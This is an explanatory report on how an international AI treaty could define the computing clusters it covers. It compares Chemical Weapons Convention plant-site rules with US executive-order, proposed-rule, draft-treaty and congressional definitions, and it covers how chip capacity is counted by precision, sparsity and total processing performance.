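# How an AI treaty could define the computing clusters it covers

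## Chemical plant sites and AI clusters: what has to be defined

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires member states to report civilian factories that make certain chemicals in quantity, because the same chemicals can be used in weapons. These reports, called declarations, go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors may visit the factories. The duty to declare applies to "plant sites", a term the treaty defines so that officials can tell which factories to declare.

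Several groups of researchers have proposed agreements that would bring AI development under comparable oversight, mostly by monitoring hardware. Training one of the most capable AI systems can occupy thousands of specialized chips for months. These chips come from a handful of manufacturers, fill buildings and draw a great deal of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. According to the paper, most existing hardware would come under oversight through the declarations that states make on joining, while satellites, informants and intelligence services would be used to look for the rest. Both methods depend on how the treaty defines the clusters it covers. If the definition leaves a building out, its owner does not have to declare it, and inspectors cannot treat it as an undeclared site.

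### Unit, plant and plant site

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines three kinds of industrial facility, each inside the next. A factory that makes phosgene can illustrate all three. Armies used this gas in the First World War, and the plastics industry still uses it in bulk.

The unit is the smallest of the three. It is the combination of equipment necessary to produce, process or consume a chemical. In the phosgene factory, this is the reactor in which carbon monoxide and chlorine combine, and its vessels. A plant is a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building" that contains one or more units and whatever supports them directly. In this example, the plant is the phosgene building, with its feedstock store, control laboratory and small office. The plant site is the whole works, which the annex describes as the "local integration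 of one or more plants" under one operational control (roughly, one organization runs them). It includes shared infrastructure such as warehouses, utilities, repair shops and a medical centre. If the same company turns the phosgene into plastic in a second building across the yard, that building is another plant on the same plant site.

The annex defines a unit by its function, a plant by its physical separateness, and a plant site by nearness and management together. It does not quantify any of these tests, so there is no set distance beyond which integration stops being "local" and no set degree of separation that makes a building "self-contained". The boundaries of a chemical works are usually clear anyway, because it has pipes, a fence and a manager.

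The legal counterpart of the fence is the "declared perimeter", which the annex defines as the external boundary of the declared facility. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a non-binding guide for governments, advises states to enter the street address of the site itself on the forms, not that of the company's head office. Where an address is not enough, the state should add coordinates or a description of the route. For each declared plant, it should give a building number or another way to find the plant on a site diagram. If one company operates the plant and another operates the site, the state should explain why it has not declared the plant as part of a separate plant site.

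### Thirty tonnes: counting in one place, declaring in another

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into schedules, and Schedule 3 contains those with large civilian markets, such as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide. A state must declare every plant site that has at least one plant that produced more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous calendar year, or that the state expects will do so in the next.

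The state counts production for each plant but declares the whole site. Suppose the phosgene building made 45 tonnes last year. The state declares the site's name, operator and location. It also identifies the phosgene building and its main activities, and reports the building's output as a range, here 30 to 200 tonnes. The plastics building needs no entry unless it too makes a listed chemical above the threshold.

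Inspection has a still narrower scope. Routine inspections under Schedule 3 apply only to sites that produce more than 200 tonnes of a chemical, and they focus on the declared plants. Inspectors who want to see another part of the site must agree the extent of that access with the host state. The treaty body can therefore know about a large site without having free access to all of it. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement by measuring the capacity of a cluster, recording the campus it stands on, and limiting inspectors to the halls that hold the relevant chips.

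Even so, the clause has a gap in it. Must a single plant exceed 30 tonnes, or may several plants reach that figure together? The handbook's summary table gives the trigger as "a plant or plant(s)" with production above the threshold, which settles nothing. Governments have filled the gap in different ways:

- The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) tells companies to add the plants together. Three plants that expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes must all appear on the form, since the site total is 40. Three plants at 10, 5 and 6 tonnes need not.
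- The US regulation, which appears in the eCFR's *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical*, the online edition of federal rules, tells companies to leave out any plant that did not exceed 30 tonnes by itself when they work out a site's production range. On that method the site with 20, 5 and 15 tonnes has nothing to add up.

Both countries are applying the same sentence of the treaty. They could also differ over mixtures. An OPCW decision of 2000 exempts mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, whereas the US regulation starts counting only at 80 percent, so a mixture containing 50 percent would count under the OPCW decision but not under the US regulation. The drafters were more explicit about the broad class of unscheduled organic chemicals. The OPCW handbook gives the threshold for these as 200 tonnes in aggregate for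 the plant site, so it is clear which plants to include.

The equivalent case in computing is a data center with three halls that hold 20,000, 5,000 and 15,000 chips, under a treaty with a threshold of 30,000. The treaty would cover this data center under the British method but not under the American one. The choice of method would also matter more than it does in chemistry. Few firms would build three small phosgene plants to avoid filing a form, but dividing chips among halls costs much less.

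### Inside an AI cluster

An accelerator is a chip built for AI arithmetic, which is largely the multiplication of big tables of numbers. NVIDIA's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, states that one H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second and has 80 gigabytes of memory.

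Several accelerators, often eight, sit in one server, or host, along with ordinary processors that feed them data. Hosts slide into a rack, a metal cabinet roughly the height of a person. Rows of racks fill a hall, which has its own power supply and cooling. A data center building contains one or more halls. A group of such buildings on one tract of land, or on adjoining tracts, is a campus. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt facility holds around 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of that many H100s. At eight H100s per host, that is about 1,250 hosts.

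The interconnect turns a collection of chips in a building into a cluster. It is the network that carries data between accelerators so that they can work on one task. Very fast links join the accelerators inside a host or, in some newer designs, every accelerator in a rack. A slower network of cables and switches joins the racks. Engineers measure both by bandwidth, the rate at which a link can carry data, usually given in gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

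The layers matter because of how training works. An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them step by step until the model performs well. At each step, the accelerators split a batch of examples between them, and each group calculates from its share how every parameter should change. The groups then have to combine their results, because they must all start the next step from the same parameters. A long training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

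A model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, needs 200 gigabytes for the parameters alone, which is more than two H100s can hold. Operators therefore split the model across several accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results within every training step. This traffic is the heaviest and goes over the fastest links. At the end of each step, groups of accelerators also exchange corrections, which come to roughly another 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. That transfer would take four seconds over one 400 Gbit/s link and less than half a second over a link ten times as fast. Over a 1 Gbit/s office connection it would take 27 minutes, for one step out of thousands. Real clusters use many links in parallel and calculate while they send, but these proportions explain why companies spend so heavily on networks, because an accelerator does no work while it waits for data.

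Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, does not require linking as many accelerators together as training does. The accelerators that hold one copy of the model still need fast links among themselves, but separate copies exchange almost no data. A company can therefore serve its users from a thousand copies spread across twenty countries.

Training and deployment can use identical hardware, and the activities overlap. In reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, developers have the model produce large volumes of output, much as it would for users, and then adjust its parameters according to how that output scored. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes verification methods designed to cover both development and mass deployment when these use thousands of high-end chips for months.

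### Where the comparison breaks down

| Chemical industry | Nearest counterpart in computing | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unit: the equipment needed to make, process or consume a chemical | Cluster: accelerators connected so that they can work on one task | A unit fits inside a plant; a cluster may take up a few racks or several buildings |
| Plant: a relatively self-contained area or building | Hall or data center building | One building may hold many clusters, or only part of one |
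| Plant site: plants under one operational control, with shared infrastructure | Campus | The landlord, the operator and the users of the chips may be different companies |

The comparison in the top row is awkward. A cluster resembles a unit in that function defines both, but under the Convention a unit is always inside a plant, whereas a cluster has no fixed place in the order of rack, hall, building and campus.

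A cluster's boundaries can also change. The cables in a hall usually stay where they are, and software decides which hosts belong to which job. A hall of 10,000 accelerators may run one training job on Monday and fifty small ones on Tuesday, with no change that a visitor could see. Chemical plants present a milder version of this problem. The OPCW's *Industrial Declarations* (2008), an earlier edition of the handbook's industrial section, describes "multipurpose" plants, where staff can reconfigure equipment and piping to make different products. To state the capacity of such a plant for one chemical, a government assumes that the plant makes only that chemical for a whole year. A similar method would suit data centers. A government would count every accelerator that the network could bring together on one job, regardless of the jobs currently running.

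Rented clusters are harder to fit into the chemical model. Cloud companies rent out accelerators by the hour, so the organization that decides what a cluster does can change several times in a day. Chemical declarations are suited to much slower changes. Under the OPCW handbook, a state can wait until its next regular declaration to report the name of a declared plant site's new owner or operator.

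An inspector can check a figure of 30 tonnes of phosgene against stocks, sales and feedstock. A trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and its size is little guide to the work that went into it. The nearest equivalent to tonnage is the number of operations used in the training run. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an agreement can set its threshold either in total operations or in operations per second. Multiplying the rate by the running time gives the total. At full specified speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, and 1,000 would take 300 days. Outsiders can learn how many operations someone has performed only from records or monitoring, whereas an inspector can estimate the rate that the installed chips could reach by counting them.

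A rate is therefore the more natural basis for declaring facilities. The Convention already uses one, production capacity, which a state takes from test runs or, if there are none, from design calculations. But Schedule 3 declarations depend on actual or expected production. A phosgene plant that stands idle for two years therefore no longer has to be declared, while a cluster defined by its capacity would still be covered even when switched off.

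A treaty could register chips instead of facilities, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues along these lines. A duty to declare every data center above, say, 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of which run classified government networks, and most would contain no AI chips at all. The report cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from 2024 that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI. The estimate is old for this industry, but the objection to using the building as the unit of account does not depend on the exact share. A treaty that registers chips would still have to define a facility, because inspectors need sites to visit. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every chip sits in a monitored facility, partly because the operator can then cut the power to all of them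 from a single point.

### What a definition has to settle

A treaty has to define how much computing capacity brings a facility under its terms. The draft superintelligence treaty sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of two servers with eight H100s each. Baker and colleagues focus on facilities with thousands of chips. The lower figure is the scale of a university department and the higher is that of a major AI company, so the same obligations will not suit both.

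The definition must also establish which chips have their capacity counted together. The draft treaty covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", but doesn't specify how fast the network must be, or whether the chips must be networked at all. A definition could instead set a minimum bandwidth, as a US reporting rule did in 2023. It must then specify whether chips count together only within one room, or across a building, a campus, or several cities joined by fiber.

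Much more is known about who owns AI chips than about where they are. Epoch AI, a research group, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It could trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but its catalog of data centers, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15 percent of the total. If a treaty required owners to report, there would already be a fairly good list of them. Its drafters would still have to decide whether the duty falls on the owner of the chips, the company that runs the building or the customer who rents the machines.

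Because data centers grow in stages, the treaty needs to specify whether a state's duty begins with the building permit, the delivery of the chips or the first day of operation. A treaty aimed at training might also exempt clusters used only to serve users or forecast the weather. That exemption would depend on the operator's word or on monitoring, since the same accelerators could start a training run the next day.

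## Three written definitions of a covered cluster

Three documents define an AI cluster in legal language: a US executive order of October 2023, a regulation the US government proposed in September 2024, and a draft superintelligence treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California, published in November 2025 and amended in April 2026. They use much the same conditions, which concern where the machines are, how fast the links between them are, and how much computation they could perform. But they combine these conditions differently, so one document could cover a facility that another does not, even if the numerical thresholds were the same.

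### The executive order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2, which is close to a declaration duty, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". The reports had to disclose each cluster's existence, location and total computing power, much as a chemical declaration gives a plant site's location and a range for its output.

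The Secretary was to define such clusters in consultation with other departments, and to update the definition regularly. Until that happened, an interim definition with three conditions applied:

- The cluster has a set of machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s connects these machines "transitively", so that a connection through other machines is enough.
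- The machines have a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second "for training AI". At 16-bit precision, this takes about 101,000 H100s.

The conditions are joined by "and", so a cluster must meet all of them to be covered. A hall with 150,000 H100s would not be covered if its links ran at exactly 100 Gbit/s, a common speed for network equipment, because the order requires a faster speed.

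Some of the order's wording is ambiguous. It defines 33 terms but not "datacenter", which could mean a building or a whole campus. The phrase "for training AI" is also unclear. It may describe the arithmetic, so that officials count only operations of a kind that is useful in training. Or it may describe the cluster's purpose, in which case a company could argue that machines it bought to serve users are exempt. The first reading fits better, since a theoretical maximum does not depend on how the machines are used, but a treaty should state which meaning it intends.

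The same definition appears a second time in the order, in a passage on foreign customers of US cloud companies. These companies were to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Pending a better test, a model fell into this class if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the definition. A customer who divided such a run between two data centers, each a little short of 10^20 operations per second, could therefore have avoided the interim test. The order's general duty to report large models did not have this gap, because it depended only on the total number of operations. (The two thresholds are related: a cluster that ran at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 in under 12 days.)

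The Commerce Department did collect some reports through a mandatory survey, which it issued on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. A firm that only rented out chips might have owned a covered cluster without receiving the survey. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which also ended the interim definition.

### The proposed rule of 2024

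Before the revocation, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, had proposed a new definition. It published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 and allowed a month for comments. The proposal covered a cluster if data center networking of more than 300 Gbit/s connected its machines transitively and its theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity".

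The Bureau dropped the requirement of a single data center without explaining why. Its notice states that it includes the order's technical conditions, then presents the new ones as proposed updates. Without that requirement, even two sites in different states would form one cluster if a fast enough link joined them. This is not certain, though, because the regulation itself requires "data center networking", while the notice's earlier summary of the same condition has only "networking". A company with two distant sites could argue that the fiber between them belongs to a telecommunications network and does not count.

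Data center equipment comes in standard speeds, including 100, 200, 400 and 800 Gbit/s, so raising the link speed limit from 100 to 300 Gbit/s exempts machines wired at 200 Gbit/s but not those wired at 400.

Two other changes settle points about counting operations that the order had left open. The figure excludes sparsity, a technique that can double a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the zeros in a calculation. A note adds that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations.

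The proposed rule also changed which actions trigger a report. Under the order, possessing a cluster was enough. The rule applies to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one, which are all events. A company that already owned a large cluster and had no plans for another would not have to report under a literal reading, although the Bureau's introduction indicates that it meant to include companies that had already built one. A treaty would need to avoid this ambiguity, since its first task would be to find out which clusters already exist.

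After notifying the Bureau, a company would have received a list of questions. The topics the rule prescribes for them concern models, such as training activities, ownership of the parameters and safety tests. They don't include the location and computing power of clusters, which the order had specifically required. The Bureau could have added further questions, but few of the prescribed topics would have applied to a cloud company that trained no models of its own.

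The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. In January 2025, Trump revoked the order that had instructed the Bureau to make the rule. The Bureau had not yet issued a final rule, and the proposed rule was not binding.

### MIRI's "covered chip cluster"

The draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, places every "covered chip cluster" under monitoring. The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" that has a capacity greater than 16 H100-equivalents, a limit that MIRI chose to make large training runs on unmonitored chips impractical. A second sentence then sets out what makes a networked cluster. The chips must meet one of three conditions:

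- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between their hosts adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together", at whatever speed.

The word "or" makes this definition far broader than either American text. It groups together chips in the same place even if no cable joins them, and chips on different continents if they work on the same job.

The opening phrase also causes a problem. Seventeen H100s in seventeen cities are a set of AI chips, and so are all the AI chips in the world, so if the phrase is read literally, no chip could be exempt. MIRI evidently does not intend this, because its commentary describes 16 H100-equivalents as the size of the largest cluster that may go unmonitored. Deleting the words "any set of AI chips or" would solve the problem, since the definition's second sentence already covers chips that merely share a location.

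That condition is very wide. One of MIRI's examples of a covered cluster is three servers "residing in the same building", each with eight H100s. The example does not specify a network between the servers or a common owner. Two such servers would not be covered, because the limit is "greater than 16". If a hospital and a software firm rented space in the same commercial data center and installed 12 H100s each, they would together exceed the limit. Neither might know that the other was there, and the definition does not indicate which of them would have to act.

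The bandwidth condition may also catch more than MIRI intended. The commentary justifies 25 Gbit/s on the grounds that internet connections outside data centers are slower. But the draft sums bandwidth over the links between hosts, so the total grows with the number of hosts. Thirty hosts on 1 Gbit/s office connections could together exceed the threshold. The American texts give a speed for "networking" but don't state where in the network an inspector should measure it.

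Unlike the other conditions, the shared workload condition depends on what software is running, so a group of small machines could meet the definition during one job and not the next. The condition is useful mainly as a prohibition, because it prevents an operator who has been caught from using slow links as a defense.

Coverage under the draft depends very little on what chips are used for. According to the commentary, chips above the limit need monitoring if someone could configure them to train or run AI, whatever their present use. The definition of an AI chip is unfinished and, according to a bracketed note, would have to be made more precise in an annex. MIRI sees no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so it relies on total capacity instead.

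The April 2026 amendment added a limit on accelerator memory. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) now defines a cluster as covered if either its computing capacity or its accelerator memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, or 80 gigabytes for each H100. MIRI added it to hinder training runs spread over many small, unregistered groups of chips.

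Like the executive order, the draft provides for changes to its numbers. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the size of a covered cluster immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, and either country could veto the change. The draft has no legal force, and MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

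### One facility under the three definitions

A company might have two neighboring buildings, each with 60,000 H100s on a fast internal network, and a single 400 Gbit/s link between the buildings. At 16-bit precision, each building could perform about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second, and the pair about 1.2 × 10^20.

| Text | Logical form | Result for the two buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | One data center AND links over 100 Gbit/s AND 10^20 operations per second | Covered only if the two buildings are one "datacenter" |
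| Proposed rule, 2024 | Links over 300 Gbit/s AND more than 10^20 operations per second | Covered as one cluster |
| Draft agreement, as amended in 2026 | (Same location OR total bandwidth over 25 Gbit/s OR shared workload) AND (more than 16 H100-equivalents OR more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory) | Covered; each building would qualify alone |

Under the order, the result depends on what counts as a "data center", which the order doesn't define. If each building is its own data center, neither reaches the 10^20 threshold and the company has nothing to report, but if the two together are one data center, it must report a cluster of 120,000 H100s. The company's lawyers would presumably favor the first reading, and nothing in the text rules it out. The result also depends on numerical precision, which neither American text specifies. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so each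 building would pass the threshold alone on an 8-bit count.

The proposed rule gives a firmer answer, provided that the link counts as data center networking. The buildings form one cluster because 400 Gbit/s is more than 300 Gbit/s. But the company could replace the link with a 200 Gbit/s one, leaving it with two clusters below the threshold and no duty to notify anyone. The buildings could probably still train a model together. Exchanging corrections between them would take twice as long at each step, which would slow training, perhaps by a good deal.

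The link does not affect coverage under the draft agreement, because each building alone has 3,750 times the permitted capacity. The only open question is whether the state should declare one cluster or two.

Much of this contrast comes from the thresholds, since the American figure is more than 6,000 times higher than MIRI's. To isolate the effect of the logic, suppose the draft agreement had the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second and no memory limit. The two buildings would still be covered, even with the link cut to 200 Gbit/s, because that is well above 25 Gbit/s and because they are probably close enough to count as co-located. To escape coverage, the company would have to separate the buildings, reduce the link to 25 Gbit/s or less, and never run a joint job, whereas failing any one condition is enough to escape the order.

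With a threshold of 10^20, however, the broader form would also cover a campus where twenty unrelated companies each kept 6,000 H100s on separate networks, if "co-located" included everything on one campus. No one could train a model on all of those chips without first connecting them. Whether a treaty should cover such a campus depends on how quickly someone could lay the cables and whether inspectors would notice.

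### Bills in the US Congress

Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues borrowed the order's definition for a Senate bill of December 2024, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill defines a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, "including those connected by data center networking" at over 100 Gbit/s. The order required the fast link, but the word "including" makes it only an example in the bill, so machines without any fast link would also qualify. The drafters may not have intended this. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

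Several bills and drafts since then define a data center by its electricity use. The most detailed is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in 2026 to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes safety laws. It covers buildings and equipment that are on one site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" and under common ownership or control. They must also meet at least one of two tests: someone uses them to develop or operate AI models "at scale", or they have a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or racks of 20 kilowatts or more each.

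This comes closer to the Chemical Weapons Convention's plant site than any of the three cluster definitions, because it combines nearness with common control. It gives no figure for operations or link speed. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of power use, 20 megawatts would supply some 20,000 H100s, or a fifth of the order's threshold. Each of the two buildings in the example would draw about 60 megawatts, so each would be covered if its racks were dense enough. Three eight-chip servers per rack would meet the density requirement. Another advantage of the power test is that an inspector can check power supplies and cooling pipes without learning anything about the software. The other test sets no minimum size apart from the words "at scale", which the bill does not define.

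Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version with nine cosponsors in June 2026, according to her office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Neither bill is likely to become law soon. When the two lawmakers presented the proposal in March, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber (*Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, PBS, 2026).

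Other proposals use simpler power thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), Barragán and Representative Don Beyer have proposed a bill under which the operator of any AI data center larger than 50 megawatts would have to tell the Environmental Protection Agency each year how the site affects the environment. This would amount to a regular declaration, though its subject is pollution. A discussion draft from Senator Ed Markey's office, *Protecting Communities from Data Center Impacts*, also uses 50 megawatts and would authorize the Federal Communications Commission to add further criteria, including provisions against circumvention. That power would be useful against an owner who divided one 120-megawatt project into three of 40. The Utah Legislature's *Data Center Definition (proposed)* has one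 category from 10 to 100 megawatts and another from 100 upward. The three buildings would fall into the lower category separately and the higher one together, so Utah would also have to decide what counts as a single facility.

The leading bills on AI safety regulate models and their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious ones as of December 2026: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The July text of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House, 2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order.

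Under the SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a federal agency could limit companies' "inputs to the development of frontier models". If the agency chose to limit computing capacity, an obvious input, the question of clusters would return, because officials would have to decide which of a company's chips to add together.

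## Measuring capacity by peak operations per second

The two American texts and the draft treaty all measure a cluster by the arithmetic its chips could do at full speed. To find this figure, an official multiplies the number of accelerators of each type by the operations per second in the maker's specifications, then adds the results together. Suppose a site has 8,000 H100s and 2,000 Rubins, NVIDIA's current top model. At 16-bit precision, an H100 can perform about 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second and a Rubin 4 × 10^15, so the site's peak is

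8,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 + 2,000 × 4 × 10^15 ≈ 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second.

The Rubins are a fifth of the chips but provide half of the capacity. At 8-bit precision, the same site has a capacity of 5.1 × 10^19 operations per second, and the Rubins provide more than two-thirds of it. The two calculations differ only in which figure the official takes from the specification sheet. A treaty that sets a capacity threshold therefore also needs a rule for counting operations.

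### Peak capacity and actual use

No cluster runs at its peak for long, because accelerators have to wait for data from memory or from each other, and whole jobs stop when a machine fails. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes in its cost estimates for training runs that chips perform half their rated operations per second.

Peak capacity is still the more practical measure for a declaration, because inspectors can find it by counting chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verification suggests that they could do this in person, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear treaty, and could begin almost immediately with current technology. A measure of use would depend on the operators' records, and it could change even if the hardware didn't. If better software let the chips run at 50 percent of peak instead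 of 25, for example, the cluster would do twice as much work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a close counterpart to peak operations per second called "production capacity", the amount of a specific chemical that a facility could make in a year. A plant that can make several chemicals has a separate capacity for each, much as a chip has a separate speed for each number format. The Convention calls the figure from test runs, under conditions optimized for maximum quantity, the "nameplate capacity". If there were no test runs, it uses a theoretical figure called the "design capacity".

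Peak operations per second is a design capacity, a theoretical figure rather than a measured one. An AI treaty could instead follow the Convention and prefer a test run, in which the operator would run a standard program on the whole cluster and report the speed. But an operator who wanted a low figure could easily run the test badly, and inspectors would have to understand the software to notice. The theoretical figure doesn't depend on the operator's effort, though it does depend on the chip maker's honesty.

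US export rules now include a check on the maker's specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to sell certain chips to China and Macau, but requires an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the specifications of every shipment. The laboratory may test a sample of its choosing from each shipment. The exporter must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to relabel a fast chip as a slow one. A treaty body could similarly test a few chips of each model and count the rest.

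The Convention's thresholds for Schedule 2, which covers more dangerous chemicals with smaller markets than those in Schedule 3, depend on what a plant has made, processed or consumed, or expects to, rather than on its capacity. The 30-tonne rule for Schedule 3 works in the same way. Schedule 2 plants must also declare their capacity, and inspectors consider it when they decide how closely to watch a site. The rules for Schedule 1, which includes the nerve agents, go further and limit the equipment itself. A state may have one small facility for making these chemicals in quantity, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and no more than 500 litres in total, not counting vessels of 5 litres or less. Inspectors check the vessels on their first visit. A treaty that counted accelerators would treat them like these vessels, as equipment that matters because of what it could produce.

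### Precision, sparsity and multiply-adds

A computer can store a number in 64 bits, 32, 16, 8 or 4. With fewer bits the number is less exact, but the circuit that multiplies it is smaller and faster, and it needs less data from memory. AI models tolerate rough arithmetic well, so chip designers have devoted more and more of each chip to low precision. (Supercomputers built for 64-bit scientific work are a separate case.)

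The H100 doubles its speed at 8 bits but has no 4-bit mode. NVIDIA rates the Rubin at 4 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits, 17.5 quadrillion at 8 and 35 quadrillion at 4. The number of chips that reach the US threshold of 10^20 operations per second varies accordingly:

| Counting rule | H100: operations per second | H100s needed | Rubin: operations per second | Rubins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
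| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 | 4 × 10^15 | 25,000 |
| 8-bit floating point | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 5,700 |
| 4-bit | none | none | 35 × 10^15 | 2,900 |
| 4-bit with sparsity | none | none | 50 × 10^15 | 2,000 |

A company with 3,000 Rubins, which would fill 42 racks, exceeds the threshold if its capacity is counted in 4-bit operations, but reaches only 12 percent of it in 16-bit operations. The phrase "theoretical maximum" in the 2023 executive order favors the highest figure. On that reading, about 2,900 Rubins would reach a threshold that takes 101,000 H100s to reach when counted at 16 bits.

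Even "8-bit" is not specific enough, because chips can do 8-bit arithmetic on either floating-point numbers or integers. The table uses floating point, which can represent both very large and very small numbers and is the usual choice for training. The H100 is equally fast at both, but the Rubin is much slower with integers. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet lists 250 trillion integer operations per second for the Rubin, a seventieth of its floating-point figure. If an operator could choose to count integer operations instead, it could own 399,000 Rubins without reaching 10^20 operations per second, and each Rubin would count as about an eighth of an H100.

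The last row of the table reflects sparsity, the skipping of zeros. Chips can skip zeros only when they occur in a regular pattern, and chipmakers count the skipped operations in the advertised speed. The ordinary figure, which includes no skipping, is called dense. Developers seldom benefit from sparsity in training, because they would have to force the pattern of zeros onto the model.

The ratio of sparse to dense speed differs between chips. Sparsity doubles the H100's rated speed, but it raises the Rubin's 4-bit speed only from 35 quadrillion operations per second to 50 quadrillion. Halving the Rubin's sparse figure would give 25 quadrillion, which is too low. NVIDIA labels the sparse figure "inference" and the dense one "training", so the words "for training AI" in the executive order would point to the dense figure. A treaty would do better to require dense figures explicitly, as the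 rule proposed in 2024 did.

The remaining convention, from the 2024 proposal's note, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Chips do both in a single action, called a multiply-accumulate, so an H100 rated at 990 trillion operations per second performs 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. If a treaty didn't specify this convention, an operator could count each multiply-accumulate as one operation and claim that reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 202,000 H100s.

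Officials could also disagree about the number of chips. A Rubin package contains two large pieces of silicon, and the same rack has gone by two names, one ending in 144 and the other in 72. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer who keeps public notes on such hardware, found it unclear early in 2026 which name was correct. The rack's capacity is the same either way, but someone who multiplied the speed of a whole package by 144 rather than 72 would get twice the correct figure. A treaty body could prevent most of these disputes by publishing a table of approved figures for each model and specifying whether to count packages or pieces of silicon.

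### Total processing performance

US export rules contain a formula that deals with several of these problems at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) uses it to decide which chips need an export license, alongside older formulas for computers in general. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

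The 2 converts multiply-accumulates into operations, so the score is simply trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. For the H100, this gives

- 989 × 16 = 15,824 at 16 bits
- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 at 8 bits.

The two scores are almost equal because halving the bits doubles the speed. MIRI's draft rounds the chip's speed up to 990 and its score to 15,840.

The Bureau's technical notes settle most of the choices that an operator or exporter might otherwise exploit. If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the longer one is used. The speed is the highest that the manufacturer claims for dense calculations. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score applies.

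Under the last rule, the Rubin's official score would be 140,000. It scores that at both 8 and 4 bits but only 64,000 at 16 bits, because NVIDIA has sped up its low-precision arithmetic far more than the rest. If a treaty restated 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits as a total TPP of 1.6 billion, about 11,400 Rubins would reach it. That is between the table's figures of 2,900 and 25,000, and the operator could not choose which precision to count.

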